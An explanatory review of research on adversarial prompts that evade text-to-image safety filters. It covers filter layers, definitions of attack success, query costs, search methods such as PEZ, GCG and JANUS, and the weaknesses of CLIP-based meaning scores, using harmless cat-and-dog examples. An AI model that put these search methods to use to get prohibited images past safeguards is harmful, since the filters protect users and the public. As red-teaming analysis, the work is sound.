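# Adversarial prompts against image generators: how well they keep the intended meaning and what they cost to find

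## Image generators, their safety filters and adversarial prompts

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best known include Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL·E and ChatGPT Images. OpenAI's users create about 4 billion images a week, according to company figures in Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The companies behind these systems prohibit some pictures, such as sexual, violent or hateful ones, and build safety filters to block them.

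A request that the filters block is called the target prompt. An adversarial prompt rewords it to pass the filters while still producing the picture originally requested. Researchers write programs that search for adversarial prompts to test how well the filters work. The quality of the prompts these programs find depends on how the generator processes text.

### From prompt to image

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes its components. The system first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) writes a prompt of L tokens as p = [t₁, t₂, …, t_L]. A lookup table converts each token's number into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can calculate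 with. A text encoder then turns the whole sequence into a representation of the prompt, c. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings.

The picture begins as random noise. A second network, the denoising network, removes the noise in many small steps, working on a compressed version of the image called the latent representation z. The text enters at each step through cross-attention, for which *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Q comes from the half-finished image, K and V from the encoded prompt, and d is a scaling constant. QKᵀ measures how well each part of the image matches each part of the text, and the network mixes in the text accordingly.

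To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the network estimates the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)], with α > 1

Here ε is the estimated noise, ∅ is an empty prompt and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent representation into pixels.

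The denoising network receives only c, not the words of the prompt. Any other text that the encoder maps close to c will influence the image in much the same way, even if a person would think the two texts mean different things. This mismatch makes many adversarial prompts possible. The random starting noise also gives the same prompt a different picture on each run, so a prompt that succeeded once can fail the next time.

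This account may not fully fit the newest commercial products. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* noted that when OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in 2026, it did not disclose whether the model uses diffusion, generates the image piece by piece as a language model generates text, or combines the two. Arguments that depend on the details of denoising therefore apply with confidence to Stable Diffusion and its relatives, but only tentatively to other generators.

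### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard can act on the prompt, the finished picture, the relation between a picture and a text, or the generator itself. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) found no existing classification of filters, so in *SneakyPrompt* they drew up one consisting of the first three types.

A text filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest text filters block prompts that contain words from a forbidden list. Others block prompts whose embeddings are close to those of forbidden words, or use a classifier to label prompts as sensitive or harmless. An image filter classifies the image after the model has generated it.

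The safety filter that ships with Stable Diffusion is the standard example of a filter that compares text with images. It stores CLIP embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, each computed beforehand from text. For each generated picture, the filter computes the CLIP embedding v and its cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two embeddings point the same way) with each concept embedding uᵢ. It blocks the picture if cos(v, uᵢ) exceeds a threshold for any of the 17 concepts, regardless of the user's prompt.

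Concept erasure changes what the generator can draw. In the original methods, developers train the model further, or edit its weights, until it no longer produces a given concept even when a prompt names it. Zheng and colleagues note that this may leave the model partly able to produce the concept and can also spoil harmless pictures. Newer methods leave the weights unchanged and steer each generation away from the concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes both kinds of method for reducing a many-sided concept to a single text embedding. With a filter, the user gets a refusal, whereas a model with the concept "cat" erased returns a picture with no cat in it.

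Text filters tend to catch more than image filters, at least on ordinary risky prompts. The benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compared a keyword list, a text classifier, two image filters and an ensemble of all four. Both text filters did better than both image filters, though one image filter detected pornography well and did worse on other categories. The keyword list's result may be inflated, since the benchmark's makers compiled the list themselves and tested it on their own prompts. Rewording a prompt also defeats a keyword list more directly than it defeats other safeguards.

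Commercial operators stack several layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, sets out the order:

- A language model checks the request against policy and refuses violations before anything reaches the image generator.
- A separate safety model, which handles both text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator, including pictures that the user has uploaded.
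- The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

An adversarial prompt against such a system has to pass every layer, and a failure at any one of them ends the attempt.

### What counts as an adversarial prompt

Yang and colleagues gave the definition on which much later work builds. Write M for the generator, M(p) for the image it makes from prompt p, and F for the safety filter, with F(M, p) = 1 when the filter finds sensitive content and F(M, p) = 0 when it does not. Given a target prompt pₜ that the filter blocks, so that F(M, pₜ) = 1, another prompt pₐ is adversarial relative to pₜ if

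1. F(M, pₐ) = 0, and
2. M(pₐ) has similar visual semantics to M(pₜ).

By this definition, a text is adversarial only with respect to a target that the filter blocks. F must also stand for the filter's verdict rather than the image's actual content, because an adversarial prompt is a case where that verdict is wrong. Yang and colleagues introduce F = 0 as meaning that the image has no sensitive content, but then no image could satisfy both conditions for a sensitive target.

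The second condition compares two images, and one of them, M(pₜ), is an image that the system under attack will not hand over. A researcher must either produce it on a copy of the generator without filters or compare the new image with the target's text instead. Zheng and colleagues build the latter choice into their definition, which has three conditions. They write the filter as C, with the opposite sign, so that C = 1 means that the sample passes:

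1. Evasion: C(pₐ, M(pₐ)) = 1.
2. Semantic similarity: f(M(pₐ), pₜ) ≥ τ₁.
3. Harmfulness: S(M(pₐ)) ≥ τ₂.

The function f scores how well the image matches the target's text, S scores how much prohibited content the image contains, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds that the researcher fixes in advance. (What such scores can and cannot detect is a large subject of its own.)

A harmless example shows why the third condition is needed. Suppose that a filter forbids cats and the target prompt describes a cat asleep on a red sofa in a sunny room. A picture of the sofa and the room, with no cat, matches most of the description and may well pass the threshold τ₁, but it fails on S, which in this case is a cat detector. A picture of a cat riding a bicycle triggers the detector but matches little else in the prompt. Both scores are needed to approximate what Yang and colleagues mean by similar visual semantics.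 Using both requires two thresholds, and a study that sets them low will report more successes on the same images than one that sets them high.

Both definitions count a prompt as a failure if it passes the filter but loses the intended meaning. Without that rule the problem would be trivial, because a request for a bowl of fruit passes any filter against cats, and a search program could reach a bypass rate of 100% by discarding the target. Yang and colleagues criticized older methods for fooling text classifiers on these grounds. Those methods change a sentence until the classifier labels it differently, without checking whether the resulting picture still shows what the sentence described.

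OpenAI's own figures show that far more prompts can pass the safeguards than produce a violating image. For the system card, the company ran prompts that it had designed to produce violating images through its full set of safeguards. With the more detailed of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% led to a violating image that the user would have seen. About 78% of the prompts therefore got through, but only about 1% produced violating content. OpenAI counts the 77% as successes for its safeguards, and under either definition above they are failed attacks. The 1% does not estimate how often a determined search would succeed, because the test prompts were fixed and no search program refined them against the filter. Automatic labelling of the outcomes may also have introduced errors.

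The safeguard determines how hard it is to meet both parts of the definition at once. With a text filter, the prompt must look harmless and the picture must show the target. With an image filter, the same picture must pass the filter and still show the target to whoever judges it. Concept erasure refuses nothing, so the first part is met automatically and the only difficulty is getting the concept back into the picture.

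### A test with cats and dogs

To demonstrate their method without printing offensive images, Yang and colleagues made cats and dogs the forbidden content. They altered the filter that ships with Stable Diffusion to block both animals and attached it to the output of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The filter then blocked images from prompts that plainly described a cat or a dog. The search program looked for substitute prompts, and the paper prints four that worked. None contains the word "cat" or "dog", though other words hint at the animal, and each picture clearly shows a cat or a dog.

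The altered filter checks only the image, so leaving the word "cat" out of the prompt would not have been enough. The image still had to look like a cat to a person, while the similarity between its embedding and the filtered concept stayed below the threshold.

For a larger test, the same team had ChatGPT write 100 prompts about cats or dogs and ran them on Stable Diffusion. This time the filter was an image classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal. It blocked 81% of the original prompts. The other 19% needed no rewording, so by the team's own definition they were not target prompts. This is a reason to check, in any study, whether the filter blocked the unaltered prompts.

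The test's results are easy to judge, because anyone can tell whether a picture shows a dog, whereas people disagree about what counts as hateful or disturbing. But the test cannot measure a company's defences. DALL·E 2 had no rule against cats, and its makers had not trained it to avoid them, so the only obstacle was a filter that the researchers had added.

### Access, and the price of a query

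The search method depends on what the searcher can see. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has this access. With black-box access, the searcher sends prompts and sees only the images or refusals that come back. Wei and colleagues also describe a grey-box case, in which the searcher can see the half-denoised images at each step but not the weights.

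Many searches treat the target generator as a black box but also use a surrogate encoder, a public text encoder that runs on the searcher's own machine in place of the target's. Yang and colleagues assume this arrangement. The searcher can query the surrogate as often as they like, for instance to estimate whether a candidate prompt is still close to the intended meaning. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so the surrogate can be an exact copy. DALL·E 2's was not, so the searcher had to assume that another CLIP encoder would place texts in roughly the same way. The more the two encoders differ, the less reliably a prompt that keeps the intended meaning in the surrogate will keep it in the target.

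Even with a good surrogate, the only way to find out whether the target system's filter lets a prompt through is to query it, which takes money and time and risks detection. The Next Web put the typical price of an Images 2.0 picture at $0.04 to $0.35, so a search that took 100 pictures for each target prompt would cost $4 to $35, and a study of 200 target prompts would cost $800 to $7,000. The faster version of OpenAI's Images 2.6 needs at least six seconds per picture, according to Mediasat, so 100 in a row would take at least ten minutes. OpenAI says in its system card that it suspends some accounts after ongoing patterns of misuse, though it says so about biological risks in particular. An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper listed a lower chance of detection among the advantages of re-using an old prompt over searching for a new one.

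White-box searches avoid the fees but require a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues consider backpropagating through the entire generator and its filters too computationally demanding to be practical. Most such methods therefore optimise something that takes less computation, such as closeness in the encoder's embedding space, which doesn't guarantee the intended image.

Any method that finds adversarial prompts can be judged by how much of the target's meaning the generated image keeps, and by how many queries and how much computation the search took. These measures depend on each other, because a search that requires less resemblance to the target can stop sooner. A low query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much resemblance the search required.

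## Why optimised prompts drift in theory, and how large the search is

Finding an adversarial prompt is a constrained optimisation problem. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the searcher looks for the prompt p that

maximises f(M(p), pₜ), subject to C(p, M(p)) = 1, S(M(p)) ≥ τ₂ and p ∈ 𝒱ᴸ

The first two constraints are the evasion and harmfulness conditions from the definition. The third restricts p to sequences of L tokens from the encoder's vocabulary 𝒱.

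Few programs solve this problem directly. Most score a stand-in that takes less compute to evaluate than the picture, and many also replace the tokens with continuous numbers. Either substitution can change what the resulting prompt means.

### Stand-in objectives

To score one candidate prompt exactly, a program has to generate a picture from it and run the filter. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) considers how much computation image generation would require in prompt recovery, a harmless related task in which a program receives a picture and looks for a prompt that would produce it, with no filter involved. With the search parameters recommended for an earlier method, each step would take at least 512 images. The team ran several of its searches for 3,000 steps, which would require about 1.5 million images for one prompt at that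 rate. Generating them would take 36 days at two seconds per image, and would cost about $61,000 at $0.04 per image, the low end of the price range for OpenAI's Images 2.0.

A second obstacle is that generation is random, so a candidate prompt's score changes from run to run. Williams and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer a stand-in that always returns the same score for the same text.

Zhang and colleagues describe how one such stand-in arose in research on prompts that spoil a picture. One team ran an image classifier on each generated picture and changed the prompt to make the classifier's answer wrong. Because this took so much computation, another team compared the prompts instead, by the cosine similarity of their CLIP text embeddings. That team wanted the meaning to change, so it minimised the similarity. A search that wants to keep the meaning can maximise the same quantity:

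maximise cos(E(p), E(pₜ))

Here E is the text encoder. Scoring a candidate now takes one pass through the encoder and no picture at all.

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) used this text-to-text comparison to shorten long prompts, and found that three or four tokens could still give images very similar in concept to the originals. When the target was a picture, they compared the prompt's embedding with the picture's. One compromise between comparing texts and comparing finished images is to compare the noise that the denoising network predicts at selected steps, but Williams and colleagues report that a prompt strongly influences the image only during a narrow range of steps, which makes the comparison unreliable.

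Zheng and colleagues point out that the similarity objective leaves out the filter and the test of content. The optimisation itself also causes a subtler problem. Suppose the stand-in's score for each candidate is its true resemblance to the target plus some error. The highest-scoring candidate out of a million will tend to have a large positive error, so a more thorough search can find prompts that the stand-in overrates by more.

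Williams and colleagues' results fit this account. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each, and used several methods to recover a prompt from every picture. All the token-by-token optimisers found prompts with a higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that had produced it. But the pictures generated from those prompts did less well on FID, a distance between two sets of images on which lower is closer. The original prompts scored 210 when run again, the best optimiser scored 280, and an ordinary image captioner, which optimises nothing for the individual picture, scored 270. The captioner and the best optimiser were almost level on KID, a related measure. The captioner's prompts were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of any optimiser.

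Wen and colleagues saw the same separation when they varied the length of the prompt. Longer prompts always improved the CLIP objective, but the generated images stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens. The extra tokens gave the optimiser more ways to raise the CLIP score without improving the images. CLIP similarity also has flaws as a measure of meaning.

### Continuous optimisation and discrete search

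Even when the objective takes little compute to evaluate, the program has to produce text. Williams and colleagues write the prompt as a table X with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the chosen token's column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying X by 𝓔, the encoder's lookup table of token embeddings, gives the list of embeddings that enters the encoder.

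Continuous optimisation adjusts the embeddings by following the gradient, without requiring each one to belong to a real token. This is efficient, but the result usually corresponds to no text. Since a commercial generator accepts only text, the program has to round each embedding to that of the nearest token. Zheng and colleagues identify this rounding as the point where such methods tend to lose the intended meaning. Discrete search avoids rounding by considering only real tokens, but it can't move gradually. Each change replaces one token with another, and the program has to score the replacement to be sure of its effect.

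A made-up example in two dimensions shows how rounding goes wrong. Let the first number in a word's embedding measure how feline the thing is, and the second how domestic. The search is after a house cat, at (0.9, 0.8), but a keyword filter has removed "cat" from the usable vocabulary. Three words remain. The loss, which the program tries to minimise, is

J(x, y) = 4(x − 0.9)² + (y − 0.8)²

The factor of 4 means that getting the animal wrong matters more than getting its domesticity wrong.

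| Word | Embedding | Squared distance from the optimum | Loss J |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| lion | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| sofa | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.73 | 2.65 |

Continuous optimisation reaches (0.9, 0.8), where the loss is zero. The nearest word is "dog", so rounding raises the loss to 1.45 and produces a picture of the wrong animal. A discrete search that tried all three words would choose "lion", whose loss is 0.49. A lion is still not a house cat, but no single remaining word means "house cat". The limited vocabulary therefore accounts for 0.49 of the loss, and rounding adds the other 0.96. Rounding picks the wrong word because it uses distance in the lookup table, whereas the meaning depends on what the encoder does with the embedding afterwards. In this example, the factor of 4 represents the encoder.

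*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows how bad this can get with the language model GPT-2. Each token has its own region of the embedding space, and every point in that region rounds to that token. For five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, the team trained continuous prompts to solve the task while staying close to one of 62 unrelated texts, including a piece of computer code. On four of the five tasks, the rounded prompts matched the unrelated text almost word for word (an overlap score of 94% or more), and accuracy fell by at most 2% in relative terms. Prompts trained to round to a correct description of the task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text.

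The team deliberately looked for such prompts in a language model, so the experiments show that rounding can lose the whole meaning but don't measure how much it usually loses in an image search. The embeddings between tokens worked very well for the model, while the nearest text had little to do with the task. Williams and colleagues cite the work as showing that embeddings between tokens have little meaning to a generative model, which is slightly different from what the experiments suggest.

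### When to round

Wen and colleagues' paper introduced a better way of rounding. Earlier programs had two main options. They could optimise first and round once at the end, which is risky given the *Prompt Waywardness* results, or round after every step, which tends to get stuck. In the example above, suppose the program starts at "dog" and moves by 0.05 times the gradient. The first step takes it to (0.54, 0.89), which is still in the region of "dog", so rounding puts it back where it started, and the same happens at every later step.

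Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps a continuous prompt P and a rounded copy P′. It computes the gradient at the rounded copy but applies it to the continuous prompt:

P ← P − γ ∇J(P′)

The small movements now add up. In the example, with γ = 0.05, the continuous point goes from (0.3, 0.9) through (0.54, 0.89), (0.78, 0.88) and (1.02, 0.87) to (1.26, 0.86), where the nearest word is "lion". By then it is well past the optimum. Two steps later it is back in the region of "dog", so the program also needs to store the best word it has visited. Williams and colleagues observed similar behaviour in real searches, where PEZ swung widely around good prompts instead of settling on one. Wen and colleagues took the idea of keeping a continuous copy from the training of neural networks with binary weights, where it had already given better results than rounding at every step.

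A searcher with white-box access could feed the unrounded embeddings straight into the generator, but this doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues compared continuous prompts with PEZ's rounded ones on four image collections, scoring how closely the generated images matched the originals. The continuous prompts scored between 0.41 and 0.55 and the rounded ones between 0.60 and 0.71, although CLIP and the generator shared the same text encoder. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to have reduced how much it exploited the stand-in.

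The text of a prompt can drift from the intended meaning while the image still matches it. Midjourney had blocked the word "Afghan" because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that reproduced the photograph without using the word, but the prompt wrongly associated the girl with the Taliban. Reading an adversarial prompt is therefore a poor way to judge its semantic consistency.

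### A bound on the rounding error

Zheng and colleagues try to limit the damage from rounding in the appendix to their paper on JANUS, their search method. JANUS draws random embeddings around those of a real prompt and then rounds them to tokens. Let e be one of these embeddings, ê its rounded version and J the score that the program optimises. The proof assumes that J is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant K such that moving an embedding by a distance r never changes J by more than K·r. Then

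𝔼|J(e) − J(ê)| ≤ K · 𝔼‖e − ê‖, which is at most about K · σ√(L·d)

Here 𝔼 is the average over the random draws, σ is the amount of random noise and d is how many numbers each token's embedding contains. The second step holds because the nearest token is no further away than the real token to which the noise was added. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the rounding error stays small if the search is centred on real tokens and the noise is small.

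The inequality follows from its assumption, but that assumption doesn't suit JANUS. The score in the appendix may be the method's energy function, −C·S, which includes the filter's yes-or-no result. Two almost identical embeddings can get different results from the filter, so the score can jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance, and no constant K can bound such a jump. Even for a smooth score, the bound grows quickly with the size of the prompt. With 16 tokens and 512 numbers per token, √(L·d) is about 90.

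Reducing the noise also limits the search. If σ is so small that nearly every draw rounds back to its starting token, the rounding error is tiny, but the search finds almost no new tokens. Reaching a different token requires a draw to cross into another region, which introduces some rounding error. The bound also applies only to the change in the score, and JANUS's energy function has no term for similarity to the target, so the meaning can change a lot even when the score barely changes.

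### How many prompts there are

Discrete search avoids rounding, at the price of an enormous number of combinations. Sources give two figures for CLIP's vocabulary. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), lists 49,408 tokens among its settings, and Hugging Face uses the same number as the default in its software. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) gives 49,152. The difference of 256 hardly matters here. If a program may change three positions in a prompt, the number of combinations is

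49,408³ ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁴, or 49,152³ ≈ 1.19 × 10¹⁴

A prompt with three free token positions has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ possible versions. At six seconds per picture, trying them all would take about 23 million years. A stand-in for the generator that scored a million candidates per second would still need nearly four years. Sixteen free positions give about 10⁷⁵ versions. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers, and leaving the other 75 positions free gives about 10³⁵² versions.

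Practical programs check only a tiny fraction of these combinations. The simplest way to shrink the search is to change one position at a time. With three positions, each step then has only 3 × 49,408 = 148,224 possible replacements, because the possibilities add instead of multiplying. The program may miss a pair of changes that work only together.

Gradients shorten the list further. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first developed for attacking language models, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the table X. One backward pass through the encoder gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. These estimates are approximate, since a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore takes a random batch from the most promising replacements, scores each one exactly and adopts the best. A batch of 512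 is about 0.3% of the 148,224 replacements.

Neighbour lists limit each position to words that resemble the one they replace. With 50 neighbours for each of three positions, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations, few enough for a stand-in to score them all. How much meaning survives depends on how the program builds the list. Khashabi and colleagues mention language research that allowed "blue" to change only into other colour names. Under that rule, a search for a picture of a red sofa would always get a coloured sofa, but not necessarily a red one. A narrower list reduces drift but may contain nothing that passes the filter.

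A population search starts with a group of candidate prompts, scores them, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by recombining and altering the best. A population of 50 over 100 generations takes 5,000 scores, regardless of vocabulary size. The search uses only scores, not gradients or a list, so it also works with black-box access, where each score may require a query. It isn't guaranteed to find the best prompt, and recombining two prompts can lose a detail that both needed.

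It is unclear how much the gradient contributes. Williams and colleagues compared GCG with a random search that tried the same number of replacements per step without first ranking them by gradient. The two performed about equally well, and both came close to their best result within the first 25 steps, then hardly improved. At 512 candidates per step, each had tried 12,800 candidates by then, out of more than 10³⁷ possible prompts at even the shortest length tested. The team could not explain why the gradient made so little difference, particularly since PEZ, which relies entirely on gradients, recovered the pictures better than both.

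These numbers suggest that prompts with a good CLIP score are common, so the size of the search space alone is a poor guide to how many attempts a search needs. If one prompt in 10,000 is good enough, random guessing takes 10,000 attempts on average, whether there are 10¹⁴ possible prompts or 10³⁵². Williams and colleagues' experiment had no filter and no strict test of meaning, both of which make good prompts rarer and the search longer.

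### Does mixing two distributions preserve the meaning?

Zheng and colleagues claim that JANUS keeps the target's meaning by construction. The program builds two probability distributions over prompts. One, Nₜ, is centred on the target prompt, and the other, N_c, on a "clean" copy from which the program has removed the sensitive words. It then draws prompts from a mixture of the two:

p_α = αNₜ + (1 − α)N_c, with α between 0 and 1

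The program adjusts α according to the generator's responses. The paper's main text says that this design "structurally enforces semantic stability", and the appendix offers a proof. Let sₜ be the average similarity to the target of prompts drawn from Nₜ, and s_c the average for N_c. The average for the mixture is

αsₜ + (1 − α)s_c ≥ min(sₜ, s_c)

The theorem is correct, but it holds for any mixture of any two distributions, because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. It would hold even if N_c consisted of text unrelated to the target, and the guaranteed minimum would then be the similarity between the target and that unrelated text.

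Suppose the target prompt is again a cat asleep on a red sofa in a sunny room, and the average similarities are 0.9 for Nₜ and 0.6 for N_c. An equal mixture averages 0.75. With α = 0.1 the average is 0.63, and with α = 0 it is 0.6, the guaranteed minimum. At α = 0, every prompt comes from the distribution centred on the sofa and the sunny room, so the program can meet the guarantee with prompts that never mention the cat, the one element that made the original prompt a target.

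The average also includes prompts that the filter blocks. If the filter blocks everything drawn from Nₜ and passes everything from N_c, an equal mixture still averages 0.75, but the prompts that get through average 0.6. Their average can even fall below the guaranteed minimum. If half the prompts in N_c have a similarity of 0.8 and half 0.4, and the filter passes only the second half, the successful prompts average 0.4. According to the appendix, at least one prompt in the mixture must reach the minimum, but the filter may block that prompt.

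The main text states the bound differently, apparently by mistake. It replaces similarity with the loss, which is one minus the similarity, but keeps the same inequality sign. With losses of 0.1 and 0.4, the resulting bound is true but only guarantees that the average loss is at least 0.1. Limiting drift requires an upper limit on the loss, which the appendix's version sets at 0.4 in this example.

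In the appendix, Zheng and colleagues also compare the mixture with a single distribution broad enough to cover both prompts, and conclude that the mixture varies less and so keeps the meaning more stable. They assume that the centres of Nₜ and N_c both lie close to the target, but this is in doubt once the sensitive words are gone. Their formula for the mixture's spread includes the term α(1 − α)(μₜ − μ_c)(μₜ − μ_c)ᵀ, where μₜ and μ_c are the two centres. Along the line between the centres, this term grows with the square of their separation, as does their lower limit for the spread of the single distribution. They drop the term by assuming that the centres are close together, but then the lower limit for the single distribution is small too.

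The second stage of JANUS does have a mechanism for keeping the prohibited content. The program gets a reward only when a prompt passes the filter, and the reward rises with the content detector's score for the picture. In the example, a picture of an empty sofa would therefore get little or no reward, which pushes α away from values that lose the cat. But apart from a term that encourages variety, the reward depends on nothing else in the picture. A cat riding a bicycle would get the same reward as a cat asleep on the sofa if the detector gave both the same score.

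## What the measures of semantic consistency detect

A content detector like the one in JANUS doesn't measure how much of the rest of the target prompt a picture keeps, so most studies of adversarial prompts also report other measures. Some compare the picture with the target prompt, some compare whole sets of pictures, and some use only the text. Researchers have checked many of these measures against human judgement, mostly on ordinary prompts, and one of the most widely used agrees poorly with it.

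### The CLIP score

Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, describe similarity in CLIP as the de facto way to measure how well an image matches a text. CLIP has one encoder for texts and another for images, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. For a text embedding t and an image embedding v, the CLIP score is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

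In a study of adversarial prompts, t should come from the target prompt and v from the picture that the adversarial prompt produced. The wording of the adversarial prompt then does not directly affect the score.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let t = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, −1).

1. Multiply the numbers in pairs and add the results: 1·2 + 2·1 + 2·(−1) = 2.
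2. Find the length of each embedding: √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.45.
3. Divide: 2 / (3 × 2.45) ≈ 0.27.

A CLIP score of 0.27 is typical of a good match, even though the scale runs to 1. CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of the embedding space, so even a fitting caption is far from its picture. For the same reason, an unrelated caption can score well above zero. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) therefore scores every mismatched pair among its 75 descriptions and 300 images and uses those scores as a baseline. A study of adversarial prompts could do the same by scoring each picture against the other target prompts.

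Researchers usually test such a measure by its rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if the measure and the raters put the images in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists correlations of 0.30, 0.17 and 0.06 for the CLIP score on three datasets. *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025), which used prompts that require knowledge of the world, reports a correlation of 0.11 for the CLIP score, the lowest of the measures tested. Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how high any measure can score. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), the raters' overall scores correlated at only 0.42 with one another, and the best of six automatic measures reached 0.31. The CLIP score was consistently weak there as well.

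One reason is that a wrong detail barely changes the score. Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou (2024), in *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation*, show six pictures, each with a correct caption and a wrong one that differs by one word. For example, a boy swinging a blue baseball bat becomes a boy swinging a green one. In all six cases the CLIP score was higher for the wrong caption. Six examples can't establish how often this happens, but larger tests show how small the differences are. *PiCo* (2025) compared six ways of generating images on 400 prompts from a compositional benchmark, such as "an oblong eggplant and a teardrop melon", and the average CLIP scores all fell between 16.22 and 16.35. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the CLIP score was similarly insensitive for a generator modified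 for safety. Questions about individual details revealed large losses in some categories, such as food, while the CLIP score stayed near 0.30 in every category.

The score can also fall when nothing is missing. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, approximate it as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose that a text contains 4 units and the picture shows all of them. If the picture contains 9 units in total, the formula gives 4/√36 ≈ 0.67. If extra scenery brings the total to 16, it gives 4/√64 = 0.5. The formula is a rough argument rather than a derivation, and the team's test supports it only in part. CLIP picked the better of two images 60.3% of the time on average. It did little better than chance (52.8%)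 when it had to choose between a richly detailed image and an ordinary one that people had preferred to another, but it was right 63.8% of the time when the ordinary image was the one they had liked less. The team had classed those detailed images as better by construction, so the test says more about detail than about taste. For adversarial prompts the effect matters because many of them add scenery to disguise the request. The CLIP score may mark down the resulting picture even if it shows everything in the target prompt.

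### The pass mark of 0.26

Some studies turn the CLIP score into a yes-or-no test. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses the 0.26 pass mark from Yang and colleagues' SneakyPrompt paper. Under its stricter definition of success, a detector must find the prohibited content and the picture must score at least 0.26 against the target prompt. On one commercial system, this definition lowered the success rate of the paper's own method from 61% to 51%.

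But a threshold of 0.26 is too lenient to guarantee that the details are right. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports CLIP scores for 22,000 images, each paired with a correct caption and an altered one. It used ViT-B/32, the same version of CLIP as the defence-profiling paper. The alterations lowered the median score only from 0.303 to 0.294, so more than half of the altered captions would have passed at 0.26. This is partly because CLIP processes at most 77 tokens, and these captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after that limit and didn't affect the score. Even in the other 57%, the score fell by 0.008 or more in fewer than half of the pairs.

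A CLIP score threshold of 0.26 also rejects pictures that are faithful to the text. *Coherence-Oriented Dream Scene Visualisation* (2026), which turns written accounts of dreams into sequences of pictures, reports one sequence that would wrongly pass and another that would wrongly fail. The first had a CLIP score of 0.263, but the study's judge gave it only 2.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text. The second had a CLIP score of 0.231 and got 4.25 for faithfulness. Its lower CLIP score apparently came from its strong visual style.

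Studies scale the score differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The original CLIPScore, designed in 2021 to judge image captions, sets negative cosines to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5. Other studies multiply the cosine by 100, and others leave it alone. The picture in the worked example would score 0.68, 27 or 0.27, respectively. If Miyamoto and colleagues used the original scaling, their scores of 0.60 to 0.83 correspond to cosines of 0.24 to 0.33, a range that includes the 0.30 typical of attack studies. *SD-MAR* (2026), which used CLIP to clean a training dataset, multiplied the cosine by 100 and set its pass mark at 15, which removed 6 of 2,074 pairs in one category and none in two others.

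Even after the scaling is undone, scores from different encoders aren't comparable, because each encoder has its own typical score for a good match. A threshold of 0.26 may be strict with one encoder and lenient with another. Nam and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on captions with one wrong object, and the larger version separated right from wrong captions better, with an average precision of 0.763 against 0.707. *LogicVal* (2026) replaces CLIP with Long-CLIP, which can read longer prompts. The reference text must also be the same for two scores to be comparable.

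### A red cube and a yellow sphere

Suppose that the target prompt is "a red cube and a yellow sphere" and the picture shows a yellow cube and a red sphere. Every word of the prompt matches something in the picture, but the colours are on the wrong objects. A measure that treats a text as an unordered collection of words, or "bag of words", can't detect the swap. If the embedding of a caption were simply the sum of the embeddings of its words, both captions would have the same one:

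red + cube + yellow + sphere = yellow + cube + red + sphere

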